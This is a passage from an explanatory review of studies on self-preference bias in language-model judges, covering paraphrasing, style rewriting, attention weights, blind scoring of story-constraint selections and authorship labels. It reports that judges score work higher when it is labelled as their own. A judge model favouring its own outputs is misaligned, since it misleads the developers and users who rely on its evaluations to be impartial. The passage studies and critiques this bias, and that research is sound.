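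The quality of the arguments could explain both results. A strong model probably writes a more convincing argument than its rival, and a weak model a less convincing one, so a judge that followed the better argument would produce the same pattern. The experiment shows that belief in the option isn't decisive for the stronger judges, because they abandoned their original choice more often when the arguments were swapped. A control by Roytburg and colleagues also suggests this, since three large judges still showed an excess preference for their own answers when both answers reached the same wrong result.

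Mahbub and Feng argue that self-preference can never be removed completely, because a judge would have to decide without regard to what it believes is correct. That is true when a judge votes for its own mistakes. But a judge that votes for an answer because it agrees with it would do so whoever wrote the answer, so it is debatable whether the bias that returned after paraphrasing is really self-preference.

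### Rewriting both answers in a third style

For open-ended questions, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair, first in an attractive style and then in a humorous one. The bias fell but didn't disappear. In the attractive style, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 3.3% to 1.4% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 18.7% to 7.2%. In the humorous style, Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 2.0% to 1.2% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4% to 5.9%.

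The researchers take this to mean that style contributes to the bias and content may account for the rest. Their check that the content was unchanged was rather coarse. They used another model to turn each Llama-3.1-70B answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, plotted these in two dimensions, and saw that the original and rewritten answers overlapped. The plot can show that an answer is still about the same subject, but it could easily miss a corrected error or a lost detail.

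The scores could also have fallen without any change in the judges' preferences, because each score is the difference between how often a judge picks its own answers and how often a panel of models picks them. Suppose a weak judge guesses and picks its own answers 50% of the time, while the panel picks them 31% of the time, for a score of 19 points. If DeepSeek-V3 improves the weak model's answers as it rewrites them, the panel might pick them 43% of the time, and the score would fall to 7 points even though the judge is still guessing. The changes for the two larger models are harder to explain this way, but they are only one or two points.

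This result doesn't contradict the paraphrasing experiment, where the bias rose. Mahbub and Feng counted only pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong, so the judge could still favour that answer because it made the same mistake when judging, even after the stylistic cues were removed. Open-ended questions often have no right answer for the judge to be mistaken about. DeepSeek-V3's rewriting also moved both answers away from the judge's wording, whereas the paraphrase moved the rival's answer towards it.

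Chen, Wang and colleagues also looked at attention, the set of weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to a model's next step. Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version each gave more attention to their own answers than the other model gave to them. The researchers suggest that this contributes to self-preference. It might, but a judge can also attend closely to a passage because it has found a mistake there, so the weights don't show whether the judge favored the answer.

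### Judging selections instead of writing

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae and colleagues avoided the problem of writing style by giving the judges no model-written text. They used a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of the 20 constraints they considered most useful for a story. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

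Each model still had recognisable habits. A simple program correctly identified the model behind 50.7% of selections by comparing each one with the most similar others, while guessing would have been right 10% of the time. A judge could in principle have recognised its own selections, or rated them higher because it favoured the same kinds of story when judging as when selecting.

When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, seven of the ten scored their own higher on average than the other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that allowed for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. After this correction, judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher. The difference fell to 0.003 points when the analysis excluded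 Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost every selection one of two adjacent scores.

Two judges could create a bonus even though they scored their own selections and others' almost equally. If a model's selections are half a point worse than average and it gives every selection the same score, it scores its own half a point too high. Judges that guess have the same problem.

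Some judges could have favoured themselves even though the average bonus was nearly zero. When the researchers let the bonus vary from judge to judge, the estimated spread was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the quality. If that is a standard deviation, around a third of judges like these would overrate or underrate their own selections by about half a point or more, and the errors would cancel out in the average.

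Chae and colleagues consider the blind result evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But the sentences came from a common pool, and the researchers shuffled their order before each judgment, so the wording was about equally familiar to a judge no matter who had selected them. The result suggests that a shared taste in content isn't enough to produce self-preference on average, at least for stories. It can't show whether judges favour familiar wording in ordinary text, where the wording differs.

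### "Your own selection"

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges, sometimes falsely, who had made each selection. The label was either "your own selection" or "another language model". Leaving out model names avoids the effect of reputation, which can seriously distort scores. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several judges and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour its own work and Gemini seemed to mark its own work down.

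Each judge scored 40 of its own selections and 40 by other models, and saw every selection labelled both as "your own" and as "another language model". The average score was 0.43 points higher under "your own", and the effect was the same whether or not the label was true. The table shows how much each judge's scores changed from those it gave without labels.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Difference |
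|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

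All ten judges gave higher scores when the selections were labelled "your own". The selections were otherwise identical, so quality, familiarity and a preference for certain kinds of story can't explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence that supposed authorship can change a judge's scores. The split between raised and lowered scores is less certain, because adding any label might shift a judge's scores a little.

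The true author made almost no difference (0.02 points). This was to be expected because the researchers had paired selections that the same judge had scored similarly without labels, so the matching already included any bias in those scores.

The effect also appeared in a test closer to ordinary work. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a uniform style, and the judges scored them from 1 to 10 under the same labels. The label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Simple favouritism should have raised all the scores, so the judges may have associated the label with a certain kind of proposal, perhaps one that is original but hard to carry out.

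Most benchmarks leave the author's name out of the prompt, so a judge could show this bias only if it inferred authorship from the text. The label experiments don't test whether judges make that inference. These experiments are more relevant to systems in which a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the prompt often states that the model wrote the draft.
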